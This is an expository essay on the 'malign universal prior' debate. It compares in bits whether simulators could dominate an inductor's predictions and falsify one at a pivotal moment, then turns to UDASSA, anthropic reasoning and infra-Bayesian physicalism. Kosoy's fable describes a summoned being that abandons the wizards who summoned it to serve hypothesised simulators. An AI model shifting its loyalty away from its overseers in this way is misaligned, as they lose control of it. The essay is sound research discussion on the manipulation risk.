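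The honest program also has to skip the long stretch of history before anyone builds the camera. Xu credits Christiano with the general point that difficulties with simple channels count against other hypotheses as well as simulators. The simulators' universe and channel need only be simpler than other programs that predict the data equally well.

### Do simulators need to know how a program reads their universe?

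Cohen objected that simulators cannot learn which channel matters. In the kind of Turing machine he considered, a universe develops on the work tapes while the machine writes its output on a separate tape. Nothing on the output tape affects the work tapes, so the inhabitants can study their physics forever without discovering what the machine outputs. For every machine that writes a 1 at some point, an equally simple machine writes a 0 there instead. If the inhabitants know only the probabilities of the alternatives, being intelligent does not help them guess the right one.

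Cohen also thought simple-looking places were the wrong ones to choose. If a machine has a large weight after many observations, it is probably one of the simplest machines that output those observations. A much simpler machine could have produced whatever happens in a simple region, so the output must come from the complicated parts of the universe. Influencing the output would then mean changing things the whole civilisation cares about.

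This last argument fails because a simple location need not have simple contents. The corner cell in the toy universe has a short address whatever appears in it. If simulators write a camera's footage there, there may be no simpler program that produces the same bits.

Christiano answered the rest of the objection by saying that the simulators don't need to know which machine they are in. The same history occurs in infinitely many programs, which differ in how they turn it into output. The simulators only want some of these programs to output the right stream.

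Suppose that a camera has recorded a string x, and the simulators want the inductor to predict a 1 next. They send x followed by 1 as a series of photons, using one frequency for 1 and another for 0. A program that swaps the two frequencies gets every bit of x wrong, so the inductor discards it. The program can't reproduce x correctly and then output a 0 where the simulators intended a 1, so a wrong guess about the channel only wastes that channel.

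The simulators' ignorance therefore adds some bits but doesn't make their project impossible. If the channels they use make up a thousandth of the total weight of all readouts, it adds 10 bits. They gain an advantage as long as those channels have more weight than the readouts that happen to find one particular camera.

Cohen conceded that inhabitants who write a particular 1,000-bit string somewhere in their universe make it more likely that the string appears in the output. But he still thought their control would be extremely limited.

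### Does the cost of this camera cancel?

Even with a perfect channel, simulators have to decide what to write on it. Cohen argued that they will want to influence many decisions in many universes, so they must divide their output among many data streams. The footage from one camera on Earth gets only a small share of that output. Specifying that share takes as many bits as specifying the camera, minus the reduction from ignoring unimportant streams. The bits needed to specify the camera then appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel.

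Christiano replied that the simulators add only the logarithm of the number of predictions they want to influence to the program's length. They find the camera by simulating universes like ours, looking for inductors whose predictions matter, and copying the data those inductors receive. This search may take an immense amount of work, but it happens inside the simulated universe, so it doesn't make the program longer. If there are a trillion such predictions and the simulators give them equal shares, T is 40 bits.

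Both descriptions follow from the same calculation. Write H for L + S + B, the length of the honest hypothesis. Let W be the total weight that honest hypotheses give to all the data streams, in any universe, that feed important decisions made with the prior. Suppose that the simulators choose among these streams in proportion to their weights. The camera's stream then gets a share of 2^(−H)/W, so

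T = H − log₂(1/W).

If we substitute this into the inequality, H disappears, and the honest hypothesis starts behind only if

L′ + S′ + C < log₂(1/W).

This is Cohen's cancellation. Suppose there are n important streams whose honest hypotheses are all H bits long. Then W is n × 2^(−H), and T, a small difference between two very large numbers, is log₂ n, which is Christiano's figure.

The length of bridge rules still matters, because it affects W. If every universe has at most n important cameras, and each needs a bridge rule of B bits, W cannot exceed n × 2^(−B). The right-hand side of the inequality is then at least B − log₂ n. With a million cameras and bridge rules of 400 bits, the right-hand side is at least 380 bits. The bits needed to pick out this particular camera cancel, but simulators still gain because important cameras in general are hard to find.

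This gain is the anthropic update, the advantage a program gets by concentrating on streams that feed important decisions made with the prior. Xu estimates part of the gain at 30 to 40 bits, assuming that between one universe in a million and one in a billion might use a version of the prior that favours a given group of simulators, and that perhaps one decision in 1,000 is important.

That alone would leave the simulators about 90 bits short, because their universe and channel take 128 bits by Xu's own estimate. They need the rest of log₂(1/W), most of which would have to come from the length of ordinary bridge rules.

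Cohen also considered simulators who save bits by copying fewer streams. If they halve the number of streams, they save one bit on each that remains, but a given camera is only half as likely to be among them. If different civilisations make different choices, these effects cancel when we add up their programs. Kosoy makes a similar point about the fable, where the simulation hypothesis is convincing for the summoned being but less so for a milkmaid, since simulators have little reason to copy her point of view.

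### A program that needs no simulators

Cohen's next objection was that a program could make the anthropic update by itself. It would sample other programs with the same probabilities as the prior, keep only those whose output feeds an important decision, and then output their data. It would concentrate on the same streams as the simulators do, without a civilisation having to evolve to select them.

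If this direct program takes d bits, it gives the important streams a total weight of 2^(−d). The camera gets the same share of that weight as it would from the simulators. The simulators can therefore dominate only if their universe, their channel and their willingness to act take fewer than d bits in total. The direct program is not designed to change its predictions at a critical moment, so an inductor that relied on it would be safe from the simulators. In effect, it is an honest hypothesis with a much shorter address, because it locates the camera by what people use it for.

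Christiano anticipated this competitor in the 2016 post. He expected that describing the prior inside a program would usually take far more bits than describing a universe with intelligent life, because even a simple program that interprets other programs is more complicated than the simplest rich universes. Cohen thought the simulators faced the same overhead. Universes that support advanced life also support computation, so a universe that naturally produced the right computation should be at least as easy to specify as one that produced the right civilisation.

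Cohen then offered rough estimates. Each range shows where Cohen expected, with 50 per cent confidence, to end up after an hour's further thought.

| What the bits must specify | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent agents emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The program has not yet begun its output | 18 | 10–30 |
| The agents guess correctly which output they can control | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to copy important data streams | 15 | 8–35 |
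| They decide to falsify a prediction later | 5 | 1–12 |
| **Total for simulators** | **96** | |
| **A direct program for the anthropic update** | **30** | 18–100 |

On these best guesses, the direct program is 66 bits shorter, which gives it odds of about 7 × 10^19 to 1. The individual figures are hard to judge. Thirty bits is less than four characters of text, which seems far too short to define an important decision. Cohen left out an unknown number of bits that even the most basic programs need, but this number is the same on both sides, so it does not affect the 66-bit gap.

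In reply, Christiano proposed a different kind of simulator hypothesis. Cohen's direct program can search many universes for an important prediction. Christiano argued that the simulators' program should be allowed to search too, for any pattern a civilisation might make to influence the prior. This single search would replace the table's first three rows. Christiano thought it extremely likely that some such pattern would be easier to specify than an important prediction.

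Cohen agreed that this would save a significant number of bits. He lowered the guess for the third row from 40 to 25, with a range of 15 to 60, after considering that the program might help select a convenient channel. The total for simulators then falls to 81 bits, which is still 51 more than the total for the direct program.

Cohen did not think a program that searches for messages would be much shorter than one that searches for important predictions. A program that finds several messages has to combine them or choose between them, and then specify how to convert their physical form into bits. Cohen's first impression was that the two programs differed in length by no more than 8 to 15 bits.

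The last two rows for the simulators could then decide the outcome. Suppose that searching for messages saves the simulators 15 bits relative to the direct program. If their two decisions take the 20 bits shown in the table, the direct program leads by 5 bits, or 32 to 1. Christiano suggested that the search could largely skip the first decision by looking for something that only a civilisation trying to influence the prior would make. If that removes 15 of the 20 bits, the simulators lead by 10 bits, or about 1,000 to 1.

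At this point the argument no longer depends on the honest hypothesis needing a long address. Both sides accept that a program can find important cameras using fewer bits than their coordinates would take, but they disagree about whether the shortest method involves simulators. Whether the bridge rule is 1,000 bits or 10,000 doesn't affect that comparison, because neither program writes the rule out.

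### Later attempts at the comparison

A reviewer of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* complained that the debate never does the necessary counting. The reviewer wanted to know how many universes full of simulators exist among programs below a certain length, and how many people who use the prior to make decisions exist among programs below some other length. The two counts might involve the same programs, since anyone who can come close to using the prior must live in a universe that allows enormous computations. The reviewer asked for attempts at numerical estimates, or at least examples of what makes them difficult.

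The computer engineer Wei Dai wrote out a version of the comparison in a reply that Wyeth quotes in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025). Dai supposes that the real universe and the simulators' universe have the same laws but different starting conditions. With K for the length of the shortest description, the lengths of the two hypotheses are

K(laws) + K(real starting conditions | laws) + K(pointer to the real planet | …)

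and

K(laws) + K(simulators' starting conditions | laws) + K(pointer to one simulation | …).

The first term is the same on both sides. Dai expects the other two to be about equal as well, because the simulators build full-scale copies of the planet and their technology develops naturally from the starting conditions. In this version the simulators' bridge rule is as long as the honest one, and their advantage comes from running a trillion simulations at once. Dai adds that civilisations like ours must be fairly likely to become simulators.

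A trillion equally weighted copies would give the simulators an advantage of 40 bits. Someone replying in the comments on Wyeth's post denies that a trillion simulations get a trillion times the weight of one. Whether they do depends on how programs locate the simulations. If programs use coordinates, each extra copy adds another address of the same length, and the advantage is the full 40 bits. But if the shortest method is a routine that recognises such simulations, the program also needs a 40-bit index to choose one of the trillion, so their combined weight is no greater than if there were only one to find.

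Wyeth concludes that the question is roughly whether the simulators' laws of physics take more bits to specify than a pointer to the planet or inductor in our universe. Wyeth at first rejected the argument because the simulators' pointer must also specify the planet. But simulators care only about places where someone makes decisions, so they can specify most of the pointer without extra bits, while the Solomonoff prior also has to cover data from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust.

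Wyeth then suggests a limit on how large this advantage can be. Intelligent life fills the simulators' universe, so given that universe's laws, defining intelligence should take few extra bits. An honest program could run the simulators' universe, identify what has spread through it, and search for the same thing in ours. It would need roughly L′ + S′ more bits than before, but could use a much shorter address. The simulators' program contains the same L′ + S′ bits, so it cannot be much shorter than the honest one. This limit applies only to finding a place with intelligent life. The honest program still needs a readout for the camera, and recognising the same kind of life in a different physics may take a long routine.

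Wyeth also thinks any advantage would shrink with time. Simulators could intervene after any of several pivotal moments, so an inductor that gives them serious weight has to spread its predictions over those moments. Whenever one passes without an intervention, the simulator hypothesis loses some weight. But the loss could be slow enough that the hypothesis keeps significant weight for many years. LessWrong's list of posts on the subject, *Malign Prior Arguments*, had nothing newer than Wyeth's post when Demski last edited it in February 2026.

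### Whether simulators would act

Someone with a precise enough model could settle the disputes over channels, cancellation and the direct program by counting bits. Other disputes are about whether simulators could do any of this, or would want to. Reluctance can also be converted into bits, and even if only one civilisation in a billion makes the attempt, the simulators lose only about 30. An argument that no civilisation could succeed is more serious, because it reduces p to zero.

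Christiano used this conversion to argue that the project would require few of the simulators' resources. A civilisation could decide at random whether to attempt it, with a 1 per cent chance of going ahead, and lose less than 7 bits. If the simulators outweigh the honest hypothesis by 1,000 to 1, they control 99.9 per cent of the inductor's prediction. Halving their probability of acting lowers this only to 99.8 per cent.

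Cohen replied that someone who thinks a pair of shoes costs too much gains nothing by taking a 1 per cent chance of buying them, because the expected benefit falls along with the expected cost. Christiano answered that the benefit here is not proportional to the probability, since the simulators keep most of their influence even when they act less often. This is right if they have a large lead, but simulators who are only just ahead would lose a good deal of influence by halving their weight.

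Cohen also argued that falsifying a prediction would be suicidal. If the inhabitants believe that someone is running their universe because it predicts well, they should expect a wrong output to end the simulation, and most would prefer to carry on as normal. Cohen's table assigns 5 bits to the decision to falsify, which means that in 31 cases out of 32, a civilisation that tries to influence its output does so to survive. Christiano replied that nobody runs all the programs in the prior. An inductor, or someone reasoning about one, only works out what such a civilisation would do, so there may be no simulation to end. It is then less clear why the civilisation should care what anyone concludes about it. Christiano expected this question of decision theory to be the main point of disagreement for many people.

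The same question arises in the comments on Wyeth's post. One commenter suggests that an inductor could refuse to do what simulators want, and that simulators who could predict this refusal would have no reason to copy its data. Another replies that an agent needs beliefs about its situation before it can adopt such a policy, and that those beliefs come from the prior the simulators are trying to influence.

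In *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist questions whether simulators would be able to manipulate the prior's predictions. If simulators can study only people who use a computable approximation to the prior, those people would probably choose one that favors fast programs. The simulators' universe takes an extremely long time to run, so it would have little weight in that approximation, however short its program was. The simulators also can't simulate their own future before it happens, so by the time they see what a program reads from their universe, it may be too late to write it.

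One reply to the post compares the simulators to one of ten experts advising a government. The expert can guess how the government decides whom to trust, and exploit that, without building a copy of the government and the other nine experts. Simulators might likewise predict how the prior is used well enough without simulating it exactly. Nostalgebraist answers that small errors could matter a great deal, because the simulators are reasoning about a prior that includes their own universe. Neither side offers a worked model, so the dispute can't be expressed as a number of bits.

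David Matolcsi (2024) argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the problem does not depend on the Solomonoff prior. In Matolcsi's example, humans ask a superintelligent oracle whether their president would later approve of going to war with an alien civilisation. The oracle honestly tries to predict what people will observe. But it recalls the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that simulated observers may greatly outnumber unsimulated ones, and wonders whether it is in a simulation itself.

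Kosoy agrees that the details of Solomonoff induction are not essential, but thinks it matters that hypotheses refer directly to the agent's own observations and so need bridge rules. In Matolcsi's example, the oracle takes simulators seriously because there may be so many of them. If that possibility is enough to mislead the oracle, a shorter bridge rule would not solve the problem.

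## Whether a long address is a reason for disbelief

Every bit of address halves the honest hypothesis's weight in the inequality. This follows from the definition of the Solomonoff prior, but it is an odd rule for a person to follow. Someone in an ordinary town on an ordinary planet probably has a longer address than someone next to the oldest star in the universe, but it isn't obvious that the person in the town should be less sure of where they are.

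A small prior probability is not in itself a reason for disbelief. When a lottery draws one ticket out of a billion, any particular result has a probability of about 2^(−30), yet people believe the number they read in the newspaper. A misprint could also have produced that number, but it could just as easily have produced any other, so the number is improbable under both explanations. A long address matters only if a rival hypothesis produces the same data with fewer bits, and people dispute whether it should matter even then.

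### UDASSA

UDASSA is the view that a long address is a reason for disbelief. The name stands for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption". Under the absolute self-selection assumption, people should regard their present experience as a random draw from all observer-moments, which are stretches of consciousness too short for anything perceptible to change. The universal distribution, or Solomonoff prior, weights this draw so that an observer-moment is more likely to come up if a shorter program outputs it.

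According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, Dai first proposed the idea on an internet mailing list, and Christiano seems to have reinvented it in 2011. Finney (2005), in *UD + ASSA*, presented it as a theory of everything that exists, but admitted that its account of what people should expect was the weaker part. *Summary of UDASSA* summarizes that account as "You are more likely to be a high measure information object," where measure means weight under the prior.

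Suppose two people in the same universe have identical experiences, but one person's bridge rule is 10 bits longer. UDASSA gives odds of 1,024 to 1 that someone having those experiences is the person with the shorter rule.

LessWrong's *UDASSA* page defends UDASSA by arguing that it can't do much worse than any other rule for choosing among observers. If the right rule takes k bits to state, UDASSA gives each observer at least about 2^(−k) of the probability that the right rule would give. But for a rule of 100 bits, UDASSA's probability could still be too low by a factor of about 10^30, and people with identical experiences have no evidence that could correct the error.

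### Numbered rooms

Carlsmith tests UDASSA on a row of identical people, all called Joe, in white rooms numbered from 1 upwards. The machine reads three symbols: 0, 1 and an end marker. Each symbol is equally likely at every step, so every extra symbol divides a program's weight by three. Carlsmith supposes that the shortest program for a Joe's experiences computes the world and then picks out his room using the room number, which is written into the program in binary.

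Room 1 takes one binary digit and room 10 takes four (1010), so the Joe in room 1 gets 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times the weight of the Joe in room 10. Room 1,000,000 takes 20 digits, so the Joe in room 1 gets more than a billion times the weight of the Joe there.

Carlsmith turns this into a bet. Someone wakes once in room 1 and once in room 2, with no memory of any other waking. The number 2 has one more binary digit than 1, so UDASSA gives 75 per cent to room 1 and 25 per cent to room 2. A bet that pays $30 in room 1 and costs $70 in room 2 then has an average gain of

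0.75 × 30 − 0.25 × 70 = $5.

UDASSA implies that the person should take the bet. But the person wakes in both rooms, accepts both times and ends up $40 poorer. Someone who cares only about the present waking could ignore that total, but Carlsmith doesn't expect to come out ahead even then. The two wakings are equally real, and a number on a door doesn't explain why anyone should expect so strongly to be in room 1. Whether UDASSA favors the bet also depends on the machine. If an extra digit halved the weight instead of dividing it by three, the same bet would lose $3.33 on average.

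Carlsmith concedes that the shortest program probably wouldn't use room numbers. The counting argument also limits how many people can gain from a short address. In a row of a million rooms, about 87 per cent of the room numbers have 18, 19 or 20 binary digits, so the weights of those rooms differ by at most a factor of nine. Only rooms near the front of the row get far more weight than the rest.

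Since nobody knows which feature of the rooms matters, a supporter of UDASSA could treat all the Joes alike. Carlsmith considers this reply but thinks it changes the method, because the supporter is guessing the prior's weights instead of applying the prior. Treating the Joes alike also gives no guidance for an infinite row, where equal weights are impossible.

### Why one is not a quark

UDASSA also seems to predict that we should find ourselves to be something much simpler than people, and Carlsmith asks why we are not quarks. A program that computes particle physics already defines a quark, so it could output the state of one quark without defining an eye, a brain or an observer.

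*Summary of UDASSA* considers a similar worry, that a person might turn out to be a table or the number 3. Finney responds by comparing only things of roughly the same nature and complexity as ourselves, but the theory doesn't define that group.

A supporter of UDASSA could instead treat the fact that they are a person as evidence that the programs that read a person's data out of the physical universe are shorter than they look. Carlsmith replies that this revises the theory after it has made a bad prediction. He is unsure how much the objection counts against UDASSA in particular, because other theories of self-location don't explain why anyone is an observer either.

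Quarks are less of a problem for an inductor because it takes the camera's data as given and discards a program that reads a quark as soon as the output differs from the footage. Such a program survives only if the quark's states match the footage, which simulators could arrange.

### Infinite worlds and extra observers

Supporters say UDASSA offers some benefits in return for these oddities. For example, it gives definite probabilities even if there are infinitely many Joes. Each additional binary digit in the room number doubles the number of rooms but cuts the weight of each to a third, so the total stays finite. Room 1 gets a third of the total weight, and the first million rooms together get 99.97 per cent.

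A second benefit is a limit on how much a large population can raise a world's probability. Under a rival theory, the self-indication assumption, a world becomes more probable in proportion to the number of people in it who might be you. If a fair coin decides between a million Joes and a trillion, each Joe should then give odds of a million to one that there are a trillion. The same reasoning would let a philosopher choose the more crowded of two cosmologies without any astronomical observations. With room numbers, the extra Joes add only about 0.03 per cent to a world's weight, so the two results of the toss remain almost equally likely.

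The first benefit doesn't depend on room numbers. By Kraft's inequality, the weights of the addresses have a finite total on any machine, though how that total is divided among the Joes depends on which programs are shortest. The second benefit is less secure, because it depends on which of two kinds of program is shorter, and nobody knows which is. If programs use coordinates of equal length, a world with ninety Joes gets nine times the weight of a world with ten, just as under the self-indication assumption. If the shortest program instead draws one Joe at random from everyone in the world, the two worlds get equal weight.

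There is also a trade-off, because the more equally a code weights the first trillion Joes, the more strongly it favours worlds that contain a trillion of them.

### Boltzmann brains

In some cosmological models, the universe lasts so long after the stars burn out that particles occasionally come together by chance to form a working brain with false memories. Physicists call this a Boltzmann brain. These brains usually fall apart almost at once, but given enough time they could far outnumber ordinary observers. *Realism about the external world* (2026) discusses the philosopher Adam Elga's principle that people should assign equal probability to being each observer they can't distinguish from themselves. By that principle, anyone who accepts such a model should be almost certain that they are a Boltzmann brain.

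To illustrate a reply based on UDASSA, Carlsmith imagines a world that contains one copy of *Hamlet* on a pedestal and a library of every possible book of some greater length. A short program can specify "the book on the pedestal". The play also occurs many times in the library, but locating it there takes about as many bits as writing it out.

The same reasoning applies to brains. If a pattern of K bits forms by chance about once in every 2^K tries, locating one copy takes about K bits, however many copies exist. For a brain that formed by chance with a megabyte of memories, this is about 8 million bits. The coordinates of an ordinary person take 367 bits, though the program also needs a readout of unknown length.

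This comparison leaves out a shorter way to find the Boltzmann brain. A program could locate the ordinary person first and then search the later universe for the first exact copy. That adds only the length of the search routine, perhaps 100 bits, to the person's address, however complicated the brain is. Including later copies makes little difference, because their index numbers take more and more bits. An ordinary person should then assign a probability of about 10^(−30) to being a Boltzmann brain. But nobody has proved how long the routine must be. If it took only 20 bits, the probability would be about one in a million, and on a machine designed to make such searches easy, being a Boltzmann brain could be more probable than being an ordinary person.

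The physicist Markus Müller also uses algorithmic probability but doesn't assign weights to locations. In *Law without law* (2017), he imagines a man called Bob on a planet, in a universe where 10^90 Boltzmann brains share Bob's exact state of mind. He considers it meaningless to ask which of them Bob really is, because an observer is a state of mind, not one of the objects that have it. *Algorithmic idealism* (2024) still predicts that an observer's next experience will probably be one that takes little extra information to compute from the present one, so Bob should expect life on the planet to go on as usual, however many copies there are.

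*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that the problem arises in every universe, with or without Boltzmann brains. Nearly all possible continuations of any record are chaotic, so a reasoner should always expect chaos unless it prefers simple patterns. With this preference, it makes ordinary predictions even in a universe full of Boltzmann brains. If this is right, the preference solves the problem, so the problem gives little extra reason to count a long address against a hypothesis.

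### Why Dai gave it up

*against UD+ASSA, part 1* (Dai, 2007) explains why UDASSA no longer seemed right to Dai. In its thought experiment, a mad scientist has uploaded a prisoner's mind to a computer. The scientist rolls a ten-sided die and asks the prisoner whether it landed on 0. A correct answer earns financial support for the prisoner's family. If the die lands on 0, the scientist makes 90 more copies of the prisoner before asking, and all 91 must give the same answer.

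If each result of the roll occurs in its own universe, there are 91 prisoners in the universe where the die landed on 0 and one in each of the other nine. The self-selection assumption therefore gives a probability of 91 per cent that the die landed on 0. Dai would still answer no, because that answer supports the family in nine universes out of ten.

Finney replied that the same conflict would arise if the copies lived separate lives for some days before answering. Each copy would then very naturally believe it was among the 91, but would still answer no for the family's sake. The 91 per cent could therefore be correct even though it is the wrong basis for the decision. Dai answered that people have no need to calculate a probability they end up ignoring.

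A commenter on Dai's later repost, *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, doubts that the prior would give 91 per cent, because specifying one of the copies takes about 6.5 more bits. That would cancel the effect of having many copies and bring the probability back to 10 per cent. As with the trillion simulations, this is right only if programs identify the copies by an index and not by coordinates.

In *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, Dai (2007) criticizes the universal distribution. This prior depends on the choice of universal machine, and Dai can't imagine what would justify treating one machine's version as the true measure of existence. The prior also excludes anything that no program can compute, such as a device that determines whether any given program will halt. Dai sees no way to be sure that such things don't exist, and worries that an AI built on UDASSA could never believe in them, whatever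 evidence it saw.

Dai concludes that the weights express how much someone cares about different outcomes, so they don't have to be objective. Carlsmith finds UDASSA's weights hard to defend on this reading too. With the three-way coin, someone would care 729 times as much about the Joe in room 1 as about the Joe in room 100, and might give the first Joe a lollipop instead of saving the second Joe's arm.

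### The xerographic distribution

Cosmologists face a similar gap. In a large enough universe, everything that humanity knows probably occurs in more than one place. A complete physical theory predicts what happens at each of these places, but it doesn't determine which one is ours. Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, objected that cosmologists often fill this gap by tacitly assuming that humans are typical.

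Srednicki and Hartle (2009), in *Science in a Very Large Universe*, give the missing assumption a name, the xerographic distribution, after the process used in photocopiers. If the universe contains N copies of our data, the distribution assigns a probability ξ_A to our being copy A. The probability that we next observe q is then

P(q) = Σ_A ξ_A × Pr(q occurs at A).

The formula for the honest hypothesis also sums over places, with a weight w(a) for each address. The length of an address determines w(a), whereas physicists have to choose ξ. Srednicki and Hartle propose testing each choice of ξ together with a theory T, and they call the pair a framework.

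The main example is a universe that goes through many cycles, each entirely red or entirely blue. Suppose there are 1,000 cycles, each with a 10 per cent chance of containing an observer. In one theory all the cycles are red, and in the other only 100 are. We observe red. If the evidence is only that someone sees red, it barely helps us choose between the theories, because it is more than 99.99 per cent likely in both. If we assume instead that we are equally likely to be any of the observers, our observation favours the all-red theory by ten to one.

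Other physicists thought that declining to assume typicality would undermine experiments. *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* (2007) argues that without this assumption, no result could rule out a theory if enough laboratories exist, because every possible result would occur in one of them, and that building a second laboratory would make the results from the first less conclusive. The cosmologist Don Page, in *Typicality Defended* (2007), proposes considering only theories whose probabilities for all possible data sets add up to 1. Typicality then enters through the probabilities. Srednicki and Hartle agree that laboratory science relies on typicality, and treat it in their framework as an assumption that further measurements can support.

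For Boltzmann brains, Srednicki and Hartle (2010), in *The Xerographic Distribution*, instead suggest setting ξ to zero for every copy that is one. If our records were chance fluctuations, we would have no reason to trust the evidence that led us to the theory. They call this choice a working assumption, and it is testable. With a uniform ξ, our surroundings should dissolve into chaos within seconds. They don't, which is evidence against the theory combined with a uniform ξ, but not against the theory itself.

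*Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology* (2017) identifies another crucial assumption, that T and ξ are independent, so the prior probability of a framework is the product of their separate probabilities. Hutter's sum has the same form, since adding the lengths of two programs multiplies their weights. But Hutter bases the second part's probability on its length, while Srednicki and Hartle leave that probability open.

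### What the honest hypothesis pays

Suppose a universe has 2^40 places and 2^20 observers, and 2^10 of those observers have our data. The length of the address depends on which places count as candidates.

| Which places could have been ours | Candidates | Places with our data | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any place, with addresses of equal length | 2^40 | 2^10 | 30 |
| Any observer | 2^20 | 2^10 | 10 |
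| Any copy of our data | 2^10 | 2^10 | 0 |

The first row is UDASSA with coordinates. The other two are xerographic distributions and leave out the bits needed to state the distribution.

The last row removes the penalty for a long address from the honest hypothesis, but also from theories that should be penalized. The program that writes out every binary number has our data in its output and is much shorter than the laws of physics, so it would start out much more probable. It would lose that advantage only as new data arrived, because it predicts no better than a coin toss. Someone who doesn't count the address therefore has to rely on later predictions to eliminate such theories.

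Later predictions can't eliminate simulators before they act. UDASSA doesn't change the inequality, so anyone who accepts UDASSA should take the simulators seriously if their total is shorter. Müller's approach probably doesn't avoid them either. It removes the question of which copy one is, but it still predicts the next observation with a form of algorithmic probability, to which the simulators' programs contribute. In Dai's view, a long address is no reason to care less about the people who live there, so someone could act for their benefit whatever weight the prior gives them, though an inductor that only predicts could not.

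In Srednicki and Hartle's approach, the answer depends on ξ. If ξ gives every copy of our data equal weight, the honest hypothesis no longer has to include an address, and the simulation hypothesis no longer has to specify the simulators' output channel or select the data stream. Theorists who still weight theories by length then compare L + S with L′ + S′. If one universe contains both the real camera and simulated copies of it, a uniform ξ gives more total weight to whichever are more numerous. Physicists could set ξ to zero for simulated copies, as they do for Boltzmann brains, but waiting a few seconds would not test that choice.

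## Ways of reasoning that do not charge for the bridge

The honest hypothesis needs a bridge rule because an inductor's hypotheses have to output the inductor's own data stream. Kosoy calls such an inductor Cartesian because it draws a sharp line between itself and the world. It has to explain why it is this observer and not another. Kosoy and Appel point out that before seeing any data, such an agent finds being a clump of dust in outer space about as plausible as being a robot, since a rule for reading data from the dust is about as long as one for reading data from the robot.

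### The Holy One

Kosoy's fable about a being summoned by wizards illustrates this need for an explanation. The being wakes in a chalk circle with no memories, and the wizards greet it as the Holy One, who will save them from the creatures of the Abyss. Their spell has given it a strong desire to help whoever summoned it. Saving the world soon looks easy, but the being still can't explain why it is the Holy One.

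To find out, it studies which simple universes produce intelligent life and what the civilisations there want, a subject Kosoy calls metacosmology. It learns that many of these civilisations would have reason to simulate its point of view. It concludes that simulators are its true summoners and sets out to serve them instead of the wizards.

The simulation hypothesis explains the laws of the wizards' world no better than the truth does, so its whole advantage comes from explaining the point of view. Kosoy thinks the simulators' strategy works only on an agent that prefers simple explanations, has Cartesian hypotheses (hypotheses about its own observations) and can reason well enough to work out metacosmology. Every powerful agent needs the preference for simplicity, and a defence that relies on weak reasoning fails once the agent improves. Kosoy therefore proposes giving up the Cartesian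 hypotheses.

One reader doubted that a sensible reasoner would ever be more than 95 per cent confident in an argument about other universes. Kosoy replied that such arguments seem weak only because nobody knows metacosmology yet, and that they would be harder to dismiss if they explained the exact values of physical constants that no other theory could explain.

Cartesian hypotheses also cause a problem unrelated to simulators. Suppose someone throws a towel over the camera and every pixel turns black. The inductor has to consider that this might change the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism. "All pixels are black" is a short condition on the data stream, so adding this exception to the honest hypothesis might take only 50 bits. Without a bridge rule, the exception would have to describe the camera in terms of fields and particles, which would take far more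 bits.

### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

In Kosoy and Appel's alternative, infra-Bayesian physicalism, each hypothesis covers both what happens in the physical universe and what every program outputs. It also contains links between the two. For example, someone who types a multiplication into a calculator may know neither the product nor the number that will appear on the screen, but knows that they will match.

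We can use the links to tell which programs the universe runs. For a program that outputs either 0 or 1, we compare how the physical world would look in each case. If the two worlds look completely different, the universe is running the program. If they look the same, nothing in the world depends on the output, so there is no reason to think the program is running.

The bridge transform formalizes this comparison and extends it to outcomes that involve chance. Suppose a lamp would be on with probability 0.9 if the program outputs 0, and with probability 0.2 if it outputs 1. The smaller of the two probabilities is 0.2 for "on" and 0.1 for "off", so the distributions overlap by 0.3. The universe then runs the program with probability at least 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

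An agent is also a program that takes the history of observations and actions as input and returns the next action. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy describes an agent that considers what the world would be like if its program, given the sight of a red room, decided to lift the left hand or the right. If a hypothesis implies that these two worlds differ, it implies that the universe runs the agent's program with a red room as input, which means it predicts that the agent will see a red room.

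The comparison only makes sense if the agent is uncertain about what its programs output. In the discussion below Kosoy and Appel's article, Kosoy explains that ordinary probabilities don't provide the right kind of uncertainty, because the bridge transform then implies that more or less every program is always running. The "infra-Bayesian" in the framework's name means that the agent instead uses a set of probability distributions and chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected result over that set.

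### Where the bridge rule drops out

An agent of this kind connects a hypothesis to its own observations as follows:

1. The hypothesis gives the laws and starting conditions of a universe, in whatever terms suit the physics. It doesn't mention a camera or an observer.
2. The hypothesis also states how physical events depend on the outputs of programs.
3. The agent supplies its own source code, which a program can always obtain through a standard technique called quining.
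4. The bridge transform finds the inputs on which the universe runs that code.
5. The agent treats those inputs as the hypothesis's predictions about what it will observe.

In a Cartesian hypothesis, specifying the address and the readout takes B bits. Here, steps 3 and 4 do the same job with a procedure that is identical for every hypothesis, so its length favors none of them. Simulators no longer benefit from an easily specified output channel, because no hypothesis relies on one. They have to run the agent's code with the right inputs, as also happens in the real world.

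The source code replaces the address as a description of what to look for. It may be much longer than an address, but the agent already has it, so the hypotheses don't have to include it. To reason this way, a Cartesian inductor would have to write the code into a hypothesis. A megabyte of code would take 8 million bits if it could not be compressed, compared with 367 bits for a camera's coordinates. Kosoy and Appel conclude that highly intelligent Cartesian agents give physicalism a small prior probability, and that the reverse is also true, because translating a Cartesian hypothesis into physicalist terms also requires the source code.

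Step 2 is the hardest to assess. Kosoy told AXRP that the prior should allow any links between programs and physics, and that evidence would narrow them down. But the 2021 article lists finding a natural version of the Solomonoff prior for these hypotheses as an open problem. Without one, nobody can calculate how many bits the links take. If a hypothesis had to state separately that a particular computer runs the agent's code, that statement would be equivalent to an address.

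Physicalism also treats copies differently from the Solomonoff prior. A universe either runs the agent's code on a given input or it doesn't, and a trillion identical simulations have no more weight than one. Kosoy defends this with the example of two servers that run the same program. If they count as two copies when they are in separate rooms, it is hard to say whether they still do when they are side by side, or whether one machine that computes every byte twice to catch errors also counts as two.

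A universe that runs the agent on every possible input has little influence on the agent's decisions, because everything happens there whatever the agent does. A program that writes out every binary number therefore loses most of its appeal.

Simulators might also try to start the agent's code partway through, with invented memories. Kosoy and Appel tentatively define the agent's choices so that it is responsible only for runs with a continuous history, in which the universe has also run the code on every earlier stage. The agent treats any other run as an outside event that it doesn't control. Without this rule, the agent could never trust its memory, and so could never learn.

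### Programs that might always be running

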